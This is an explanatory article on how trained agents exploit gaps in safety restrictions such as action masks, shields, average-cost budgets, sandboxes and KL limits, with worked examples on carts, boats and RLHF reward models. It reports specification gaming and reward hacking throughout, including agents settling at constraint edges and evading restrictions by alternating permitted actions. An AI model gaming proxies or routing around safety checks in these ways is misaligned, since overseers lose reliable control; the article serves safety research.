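# How optimization exploits gaps in safe-by-construction agent designs

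## What makes an agent safe by construction, and where does the guarantee end?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It might steer a delivery drone, move a robot arm or work through office tasks on a computer. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers rarely write a modern agent's policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy over many practice runs, or episodes, to increase its expected reward. The reward is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for a result the designers want but find hard to measure.

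The proxy can increase even when the agent doesn't achieve the intended result. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers intended, and a particular way of doing so, such as the flip, is an exploit.

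Designers can repair the reward or penalize dangerous behavior, but neither guarantees safety. A learner has to try actions to find out what they do, and Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that even an agent that has finished exploring may choose an unsafe action. Some designers therefore limit what the agent can do. The policies that remain available to the learner form its policy class, and any built-in limit that shrinks this class is a restriction. An agent is safe by construction if its design ensures that it meets a stated safety property whatever it learns, provided that the design's assumptions hold.

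### Common restrictions

In each situation, an action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the agent can pick only permitted ones. Masks are easiest to build when the agent has few possible actions. Several standard learning algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input.

A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe actions before they are executed. Some filters substitute a fixed fallback, such as braking. Others compute the permitted action closest to the proposed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this method action projection. An agent that trains with a filter may come to rely on its corrections.

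With a cost budget, designers assign a cost to undesirable events and train the agent to earn reward while keeping total cost under a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that the usual mathematical version limits only the average cost. A budget of one unit per run therefore allows a policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and 100 units in the hundredth.

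Software agents, such as language models that write code or send email, usually work under other kinds of limits, such as a sandbox, which confines the agent to part of a computer system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that lets the company's coding agent, Claude Code, change files only in specific directories and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandbox reduces the damage from a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk. For example, if the agent has network access, data it can read may still leak.

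A tool allowlist limits the agent to a fixed set of functions, such as "send email" or "transfer money". This makes rules easier to enforce but limits what the agent can compute or combine, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). Designers can also check how the agent uses each tool. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and checked every proposed tool call against them before it ran. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, while guarded agents made none. When each refusal came with the violated rule and a hint, the agents' success at their tasks did not change significantly.

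### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety guarantee into three components. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the agent satisfies the specification relative to the model. For a restricted agent, the desired property holds for every policy in the restricted class if the model is right, the checks run when they should, and the specification captures what the designers meant.

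Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the designers' method can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The permitted actions in a state are those that score 1. An action scores 1 only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one permitted action. If the agent starts in a state with a permitted action and takes only permitted actions, then by induction it never reaches an unsafe state or runs out of permitted actions. The guarantee therefore holds for every policy restricted to permitted actions.

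This argument doesn't depend on how the agent picks among the permitted actions. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to understand the learned policy. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a probabilistic guarantee for their filter that holds even if the policy is an arbitrary neural network. Their proof relies on a simple backup controller, a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely, and assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves.

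Because the theorem covers all permitted policies, it can't be used to predict which of them training will produce. That depends on the proxy reward and on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training selects for whatever raises the reward. For example, a filter that prevents a robot arm from hitting the table would still allow the Lego flip.

### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls toward a wall at speed v. The wall is a distance d away, and the brakes can slow the cart at a rate of at most a. Braking to a halt takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the cart needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The rule is therefore that the cart may continue only while

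v²/(2a) ≤ d.

At 4 meters per second, with brakes that reduce speed by 2 meters per second every second, the stopping distance is 4 meters. At twice the speed, it is 16 meters. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) derives essentially the same rule for a car approaching a stop sign and uses a theorem prover to show that the car never passes the sign.

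The cart's slack is d − v²/(2a), the gap between the two sides of the inequality. While the slack is positive, a filter can pass on any command from the learned policy. When the slack reaches zero, the filter must apply full braking. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the slack stays constant and the cart stops in time.

This is a small example of a general design. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter as a fallback policy (here, full braking), a monitor (the inequality) and an intervention scheme (replacing the command). The filtered system stays safe if it starts in the region that the fallback can keep it in and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor.

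### Where the cart's guarantee ends

The check covers one action at a time. This is enough to prevent collisions with the wall, since a cart that can always stop in time never has to hit it. But designers often care about what happens over a whole run. For example, alternating between hard acceleration and hard braking might overheat the brakes, even though each command passes the check.

Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one at each step. The risky action leads to a bad state one time in ten, and the specification limits the risk over the whole run to 10%. A shield that counts only the risk still ahead will allow the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the safe action at every later step. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about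 34%.

Checks can take the whole run into account. Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total permitted risk among the steps so that their combined risk cannot exceed the limit. For software agents, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how a gate can keep a running total of payments to each recipient and refuse any transfer that would exceed a daily cap. This works only for totals the gate was built to track. Otherwise, checking happens tool by tool rather than end to end, as *LACUNA* (2026) observes of common tool protocols.

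The check also happens at particular moments. The stopping rule assumes that braking begins the instant the slack reaches zero. Quesel and colleagues consider such continuous monitoring difficult, if not impossible, to implement, because real sensors report at intervals. If up to ε seconds can pass between checks, and the cart can accelerate at a rate of up to A in the meantime, the cart may accelerate only if

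v²/(2a) + (A/a + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ d.

The expression Aε²/2 + εv is the distance the cart covers while it accelerates for one full interval. Multiplying it by A/a gives the extra braking distance for the speed the cart has gained. Because the added term grows with v, no fixed margin is large enough for every speed.

A similar problem affects control barrier functions, a popular family of filters that limit how quickly a system can approach the edge of its safe region. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) explains that their standard condition assumes the controller computes and applies commands continuously. The paper modifies the safe region for controllers that update at intervals.

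The guarantee also depends on a model. The a in the cart's rule is the braking power the designers believe the cart has. On a wet floor the true value may be lower, and then the inequality allows commands that drive the cart into the wall. Quesel and colleagues handle uncertain brakes by using the weakest braking power the designers can guarantee, and bad roads by adding a bound on how much the surface can reduce it. Both repairs work only if the true values stay within the assumed bounds.

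The cart also needs correct readings of v and d. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates, with justified bounds on their uncertainty, among a safety filter's practical requirements. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

A model can also be wrong in a way that makes unsafe behavior impossible by definition. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. In a careless version of the model, the equations of motion apply only up to that speed, so the modeled car can never exceed it. The proof succeeds, but it would also succeed for a controller that only accelerates.

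Finally, the rule may not match what the designers intended. The cart's rule concerns only a wall, so it does not cover a person standing in front of the wall or a load of glassware that slides off under full braking. A cart that never moves satisfies the rule but makes no deliveries. If the designers reward distance traveled as a proxy for deliveries, the cart can collect the reward by shuttling back and forth over the same stretch of floor, without breaking the rule.

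Some intentions are also much easier to write down than others. Ray considers an email and payments assistant that must respect a spending cap and must not send personal data to unapproved recipients. A program can check the cap exactly, but whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge can assess. Ray uses "certified" to refer to the conditions in the formal policy or to a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions, and he explicitly excludes universal safety.

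An agent can cause harm by breaking its safety rule or while following it. If the cart hits the wall because its brakes were weak or a check came late, it has broken the rule, and the remedy is better models or faster checks. If it ruins the glassware while staying clear of the wall, it has followed the rule and the proof was correct. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often accept such harm in advance by weakening the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which unavoidable collisions that others cause do not count as violations. An autonomous car can satisfy a rule like that throughout a serious crash. Counting violations misses this kind of harm. Sankar and colleagues report zero forbidden calls, but that count does not show what the agents did with the permitted ones.

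### Why random testing can miss what an optimizer finds

Testing can find gaps in a restriction, but rare failures take many trials to detect. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing a failure rate is below one in a million takes at least a million random trials. They trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, and afterward it fell about once every 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran several thousand episodes would probably have seen no falls.

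To find failures, the researchers then trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the agent and used it to select the most dangerous starting positions. In the median case, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing took about 110,000. In a driving simulator, the figures were 5 and 1,000.

Uesato and colleagues searched over starting positions for failures, whereas a learner searches over policies for reward. But in both cases earlier results direct later attempts, which random testing lacks. Suppose that an exploit requires ten particular actions in a row, with four options at each step. Random choices will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. If the reward rises a little after the first few correct actions, however, training makes those actions more common, then the next ones, until the agent performs the whole sequence routinely.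 (An exploit that pays only at the very end is much harder to learn, so some gaps will escape the learner too.)

Which gaps a learner finds also depends on how capable it is. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight error in the specification with an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm would miss. A restriction that worked for one generation of agents may therefore have gaps that those agents were too weak to find.

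## Why do trained agents settle at the edge of what is permitted?

Training favors whichever policy earns the most proxy reward among those a restriction permits. If more of something always earns more reward, that policy uses as much of it as the restriction allows.

Suppose the cart has to travel 16 meters from a standstill to a loading dock at the wall, and its designers reward it for arriving quickly. The motor and the brakes can each change its speed by 2 meters per second every second. The fastest safe run is full acceleration for 8 meters and then full braking for the other 8. It takes about 5.7 seconds, while a run at half power takes 8. In the fast run, the cart's slack is zero from the midpoint onward. A safety filter would pass every command, yet the cart would hit the wall if its brakes were even slightly weaker than the designers assumed.

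In optimization theory, a limit is active if the best solution leaves no slack. This is common because if a policy could earn more reward by using a little more of the slack, without breaking the limit, it isn't the best permitted policy. The argument requires only that the reward keeps rising up to the limit and that the agent can make small changes.

A limit's shadow price is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as designers loosen the limit. It is usually positive when the best policy reaches the limit, and zero when the best policy stops short of it, because loosening the limit then changes nothing. The shadow price therefore also indicates how much an agent could gain by finding a way around the limit.

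Some limits do not affect the best policy. Suppose driving at speed v earns a reward of 6v − v², where the squared term accounts for energy use. This reward peaks at v = 3, so a speed limit of 4 is inactive. A speed limit of 2 is active, with a shadow price of 2 points per unit of speed. Designers who rely on a limit for safety may leave safety out of the reward, which then gives the agent no reason to stop short of the limit.

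### Why extreme actions often pay

The cart's fastest run uses only full acceleration and full braking, which control engineers call bang-bang control. It tends to arise when the objective is linear in the action, because a sloping line over an interval is highest at one end.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use a theorem from control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle, to work out when this happens. They consider a system whose state s responds linearly to an action a between −1 and 1:

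ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a.

The agent maximizes the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r is the reward for being in a state and c is the cost of acting. According to the principle, the best action at each moment maximizes

m·a − c(a),

where m is the rate at which pushing in the positive direction adds to future reward. If acting costs nothing, this is a straight line with slope m, so the best action is 1 when m is positive and −1 when m is negative. (When m is exactly zero, the principle doesn't determine the action, and the best policy may need to switch between the extremes very fast.) If the cost is |a|, doing nothing becomes a third option, and the best action is generally −1, 0 or 1. If the cost is a², the expression peaks at a = m/2, so moderate actions are best whenever m lies between −2 and 2.

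Seyde and colleagues then tested whether trained agents follow this pattern. A policy for a simulated robot normally outputs a bell curve over the possible forces at each joint, and the agent samples a force from it. The researchers replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between the largest force in one direction and the largest force in the other. They made this change in four learning algorithms and compared both versions on eight benchmark tasks, such as making a simulated dog walk. Six of the tasks had no penalty for acting.

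The coin-flip agents, which could choose only the extreme forces, generally performed as well as the ordinary agents, which could choose any force. On several tasks, the ordinary agents also mostly chose the extremes. In another experiment, coin-flip agents learned by imitating trained ordinary agents. They did well on every task except humanoid walking, one of the two tasks that penalize agents for acting.

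The exceptions also fit the theory. On a pole-balancing task, the ordinary agents used extreme forces to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it balanced. The coin-flip agents balanced the pole too, but they kept using large forces and incurring the penalty for them.

These were simulations, and on a real robot extreme forces waste energy and wear out parts. Designers can discourage such forces by penalizing large or abrupt actions. Seyde and colleagues found that these penalties make behavior smoother, but on tasks where rewards were rare, ordinary agents minimized the penalty by barely acting, so they never found the reward.

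### Spending a cost budget

The standard model for cost budgets, the constrained Markov decision process, limits only the expected cost. Suppose that an agent takes one action per episode. A risky action earns 10 at a cost of 1, a safe action earns 4 at no cost, and the budget allows an expected cost of 0.1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p,

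and its expected cost is p. Every increase in p pays, so the best policy sets p = 0.1 and earns 4.6.

If a cost of 1 represents a collision, this agent is "safe on average" even though it collides in one episode out of ten. The collisions are part of the best policy, so more training would not remove them, and an agent that avoided them would earn only 4 points. The shadow price is 6 points per unit of cost, so even a tenfold cut in the budget would leave the agent colliding in 1% of episodes.

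The best policy in this example has to choose randomly between the two actions, since always choosing the safe one leaves the budget unused and always choosing the risky one exceeds it tenfold. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that problems of this kind may not have a deterministic optimal policy.

Damage can vary widely between episodes even when the average is exactly at the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study an agent that chooses at each step between going left, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step, or 5/6 for a limit of 5. About a sixth of episodes then end with no damage, a third cause more than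 5 units, and 13% cause more than 10.

Designers can instead require that the total cost stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate, stricter kind of constraint. In the collision example, it rules out the risky action entirely, which lowers the score by 0.6 points per episode. In Castellano and colleagues' example with a limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, which requires the agent to track how much of its budget remains. The agent never exceeds the limit, but it still uses the whole allowance in every episode.

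Averages cause a similar problem in language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines training methods that keep a model's average harmfulness score below zero, where any response that scores above zero counts as unsafe. A response that scores −10 can then offset one that scores 5, which the researchers call "safety compensation." They started with a model that met the average limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under the same limit made it no safer.

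Peng and colleagues' alternative counts only the harm above zero, so very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. On one small model, an established method that limits the average harm score brought it down to −6.9, well within the limit, but 23% of responses were still unsafe. The alternative reduced the unsafe share to about 9%. It penalizes unsafe responses but doesn't guarantee safety, and its results depend on the scoring model. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 judged only 69% of the alternative's responses safe, compared with 46% for the established method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that enforcing a limit on every possible response would make training brittle.

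### Limits on distance from a trusted policy

Developers of language models often limit how far training can move a policy from one they trust. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The score is a proxy for human preference, and it's least reliable on responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Developers therefore penalize or cap the policy's distance from the base model, the language model before this training.

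The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base policy Q gives output x the probability Q(x) and the trained policy P gives it P(x), the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. Because P(x) weights each term, a huge relative increase in an output's probability costs little if the output remains rare.

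Suppose that a freak output has a probability of 0.000001 under the base policy, and that training raises it to 0.01 while scaling all other outputs down evenly. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

If the reward model overscores this output by 1,000, the change adds about 10 to the expected proxy reward. If scores followed a bell curve instead, 0.082 nats could raise the average by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

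Rarer outputs can add even more expected reward for a given KL divergence from the base model. If an output has a base probability of one in ten billion and the reward model overscores it by 100,000, raising its probability to 0.0001 also adds about 10 to the expected reward, but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.0013 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base policy does not limit its proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed. Let F(t) be the probability that the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t. The reward is heavy-tailed if F(t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(kt)F(t) grows without limit for any k > 0. In that case, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

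Kwa and colleagues construct such a policy by raising the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the expected reward. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases, whatever the value of c. If the high scores come from errors in the reward model, true quality needn't improve.

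If the tails are instead light, shrinking at least as fast as some exponential, a KL limit also limits the expected reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the KL penalty increases true quality without limit.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. An automated search found some high-scoring text, but the base model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and added less than 0.03 to the expected reward. So a KL limit does not rule out the freak output in the calculation above, but the researchers did not find one. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they warn that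 future reward models may have heavier tails.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough to protect true quality if the errors depend on it. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores excellent answers accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones, so the highest scores go to mediocre answers that it greatly overrates. They suggest that this kind of dependence could explain why true quality fell under heavy optimization in earlier experiments.

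KL limits help in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that training with a KL penalty worked fairly well, while training without such a safeguard usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A different safeguard, penalizing large gradients, generally did better still. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that errors in the proxy matter more as the KL penalty shrinks.

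But distance from the base model is only a stand-in for whether the reward model is accurate on the outputs that training favors, which is what developers care about. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but it was unnecessary with one built to avoid overestimates, and training found good policies far from the base model.

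Developers can also measure distance with Rényi divergence, a related quantity that gives more weight to large probability ratios. One version is log Σ P(x)²/Q(x). With this version, the freak output adds 4.6 nats instead of 0.08, and the rarer output adds 4.6 instead of 0.0013. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of heavy tails.

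### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that deliberately stops short of choosing the highest-scoring action (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

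If D(a) is the base probability of action a, a quantilizer chooses each action it keeps with probability D(a)/q and never chooses the others. (An action on the boundary may get a smaller share.) Its probability of choosing any action is therefore at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a causes, including harm that the designers never thought of. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base distribution).

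With q = 0.01 and a base harm of 0.0001, the expected harm is at most 0.01, and it reaches that level only if all the harm comes from actions in the top 1%. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action has no such bound, because it may always choose an action that has almost no probability under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce the freak output from the KL example at most once in 10,000 tries, so overscoring it by 1,000 would add at most 0.1 to the expected proxy reward instead of 10.

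A quantilizer also settles at the edge of a limit. It earns the highest expected proxy reward of any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. The protection comes from limiting the probability ratio of each action, whereas a KL limit constrains only an average across actions.

Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, has a similar cap. The model produces N responses, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A response can win only if it's among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, best-of-N comes close to the highest proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence. However, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that it remains vulnerable to gaming if the reward model is accurate only on typical responses, and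 proposes lowering the scores of unusual ones.

Quantilizing reduces performance. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected proxy reward can be no higher than the average of the base distribution's top 1%, and it never chooses an action that the base distribution never takes. A smaller q raises the expected proxy reward but loosens the bound on harm in proportion.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If base actions cause an accident 2% of the time, the bound for q = 0.01 is 200%, which rules out nothing. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Repetition is a concern partly because the cap applies to each decision separately. Over three decisions with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence could become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a base distribution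 over plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that designers may know only the net effect of whatever their proxy leaves out. If the proxy misses large benefits as well as harms, the benefits can hide the harms in the base distribution's average. A quantilizer could then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey shows that if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

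Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simple games with flawed proxies. Ordinary learners gamed the proxy in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers on the true objective. In one game, the reward measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an ordinary learner made the robot lean until it fell over. However, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only on the hopping robot. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

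### More capable agents

These results mostly describe the best permitted policy, and a weak learner may never find it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how gaming changes as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and playing a video game. They varied the size of the policy's neural network and, on some tasks, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

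For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of the five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp because this let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed. The waiting car never got through, and the average commute became longer.

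The other four proxies caused no such drop. In one version of the video game, larger networks flew more skillfully and earned more of both the proxy and the true reward. A capable agent with a flawed proxy therefore doesn't always game it, and it's hard to tell in advance when it will. The proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated even when gaming occurred.

Pan and colleagues' test of action precision comes closest to testing restrictions. They rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network size fixed. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In that task, a coarser set of actions would have reduced the harm while barely lowering the proxy reward. The result comes from a single traffic simulator, though, and coarse actions don't necessarily make an agent weak. Seyde and colleagues' agents had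 only two options per joint and still matched agents with a full range.

The researchers also tried to detect gaming by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, ranking a problematic policy above an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can evidently game a proxy without acting very differently from a trusted agent, at least by these measures.

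Proxy and true reward also diverge in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested these models in gridworlds, small maze-like environments where the agent sees one reward while researchers track a hidden safety score. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the safety score did not improve and sometimes fell. The paper suggests that standard fixes, such as better exploration, may not solve this problem, because the problem arises from optimizing a proxy with a capable model, not from particular training choices.

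## Can an agent get a forbidden result by alternating permitted actions?

Suppose a boat travels at 1 meter per second, and its designers don't want it to head straight down a channel. They mask every heading except 45° left and 45° right of the channel's direction. Either heading takes the boat forward at about 0.71 meters per second and sideways at the same speed. If the boat alternates between them every 0.1 seconds, it moves 7 centimeters to one side and then 7 centimeters back, so in effect it travels straight down the channel at 0.71 meters per second without ever taking the forbidden heading.

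Switching very fast between permitted actions in this way is called chattering. The mask still slows the boat by 29% compared with the direct heading, and it prevents the boat from stopping or turning back. But by changing how it divides its time between its two headings, the boat can follow any course between them. For example, if it heads left 75% of the time, it drifts left at about 0.35 meters per second while it moves forward.

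### The relaxation theorem

The boat illustrates a general result in control theory, the Filippov–Ważewski relaxation theorem. Let F(x) be the set of velocities that an agent's permitted actions can produce in state x, where "velocity" means the rate of change of anything the state includes, such as position or temperature. The convex hull, conv F(x), is the set of all weighted averages of those velocities. For the boat, F contains two velocities, and the hull is the line segment between them. The midpoint points straight down the channel.

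The theorem compares two kinds of path:

dx/dt ∈ F(x) and dz/dt ∈ conv F(z).

A path x uses only permitted actions, while a path z may also use blends that no single permitted action produces. Ingalls, Sontag and Wang (2018), in *An Infinite-Time Relaxation Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, explain that the permitted paths can come as close as desired to the blended ones. For any blended path z that lasts a finite time T, and any tolerance ε > 0, some permitted path x starts at the same point and satisfies

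|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ ε for all t from 0 to T.

Suppose the agent acts in short cycles of length h and spends a share pᵢ of each cycle on the action that produces velocity vᵢ. Over one cycle it moves h(p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …), the same displacement the blend would produce. It leaves the blended path during the cycle, but only by a distance it can cover in that time, so halving h halves the detour.

In most systems the velocities depend on the state, so a small detour also changes later velocities. The theorem therefore requires F to be Lipschitz, which means the permitted velocities in two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. A small error can then grow by a factor of at most e^(LT) over the run. This factor may be huge, but it doesn't depend on h, so faster switching can still make the final error arbitrarily small.

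The theorem's conditions exclude some cases. Ingalls and colleagues give an example in which no permitted path from the same starting point stays close to the blended path forever, although one from a slightly different starting point does. An action mask that changes abruptly between neighboring states generally isn't Lipschitz, so the theorem gives no guarantee for paths that cross between those states.

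### How fast the agent has to switch

The theorem guarantees that a suitable switching pattern exists but doesn't show how to construct one. In *Consistent Approximations for the Optimal Control of Constrained Switched Systems*, Vasudevan, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018) note that an earlier method needed a computationally demanding search to find the pattern, and they prove a version of the theorem that shows how to construct it.

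Sum-up rounding is a simple way to construct a pattern. Engineers use it for equipment with only a few settings, such as gears or on-off valves. They compute the best blend of actions and divide the time into intervals of length Δt. In each interval, they choose the action that would fall furthest behind its planned total time if they didn't choose it.

Suppose the plan is for the boat to head left 75% of the time, with intervals of one second. By the end of the first second, it should have spent 0.75 seconds heading left and 0.25 heading right, so it heads left. By the end of the next, the planned totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Both headings now lag by 0.5 seconds, and the boat breaks the tie by heading left again. In the third second, right lags by 0.75 and left by 0.25, so the boat heads right. It heads left in the fourth, which makes both totals match the plan, and the pattern repeats.

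Sager, Bock and Diehl, in *The Integer Approximation Error in Mixed-Integer Optimal Control*, prove that with n actions, of which exactly one is active at a time, no action's total time ever differs from the plan by more than (n − 1)Δt. *Approximation Properties and Tight Bounds for Constrained Mixed-Integer Optimal Control* (2016) improves this to a limit that grows only with the logarithm of n. Makarow and Kirches (2024), in *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control*, use the tight limit, which is

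(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)Δt.

This is 0.5Δt for two actions and about 1.9Δt for ten.

Sager and colleagues also show how far such a timing error can push the system off its planned path. If the largest timing error is ε, the distance at time t is at most

(M + Ct) ε e^(Lt),

where M limits the size of the velocities and C limits how quickly they change along the path. The boat's two velocities never change, so C and L are zero. With intervals of 0.1 seconds, ε is 0.05 seconds, and M is 1.41, the sum of the two sideways speeds. The formula gives 7 centimeters, which is exactly how far the boat strays.

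In systems where errors grow, the bound is much weaker. With L equal to 1 per second, the last factor reaches about 22,000 after ten seconds, so following a fixed plan might require impossibly fast switching. An agent that observes its state can correct errors as they arise. Makarow and Kirches simulated a controller that replanned every 0.15 seconds to hold an oscillator at an unstable resting point. This requires no push on average, but the controller could only push at full strength in either direction. When it held each push for the full 0.15 seconds, the system kept oscillating. When it could switch every 0.015 seconds, the system stayed close to the resting point. The largest gap between the actual and planned states after one planning step fell from 0.104 with the slowest switching to 0.0024 when the controller could switch every 0.005 seconds.

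Engineers designed that controller to switch, but an agent can learn similar behavior. Seyde and colleagues' coin-flip agents did so when they balanced a pole, getting the effect of moderate forces without being able to apply them.

Whether training favors fast switching depends on the task. In a wide channel, a slow zigzag moves the boat forward as quickly as a fast one, so a reward for progress doesn't favor either, but in a narrow channel only a fast zigzag avoids the banks. In other tasks, the best policy chatters even though moderate actions are available. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls* (Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2013) describes a classic problem in which a controller must bring a moving object to rest at a target while keeping it as close to the target as possible along the way. The best control alternates between full force in each direction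 at ever shorter intervals, switching infinitely many times before the object arrives. The paper reports that chattering is common in optimal control.

### Which rules alternation defeats

An agent can defeat a rule about momentary actions by alternating between permitted ones if the effect that the rule should prevent is an average of permitted effects. The boat's mask forbids the headings between two permitted headings, but the boat can travel in a forbidden direction on average by alternating between the two. If the permitted velocities form a convex set, any average of them is also permitted, so alternating adds nothing. For example, a boat that may travel in any direction at up to 1 meter per second can't average more than that by switching between velocities.

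To keep alternation from producing new average effects, the set of effects has to be convex, and a gap-free range of commands doesn't ensure this. Suppose a motor accepts any command from 0 to 10, pushes in proportion to the command, and heats up in proportion to its square. Alternating equally between 0 and 10 produces the same average push as a steady 5 but twice the heat, since the average of 0 and 100 is 50 and the square of 5 is 25. Designers who chose the command range with steady use in mind might not expect that much heat for that average push.

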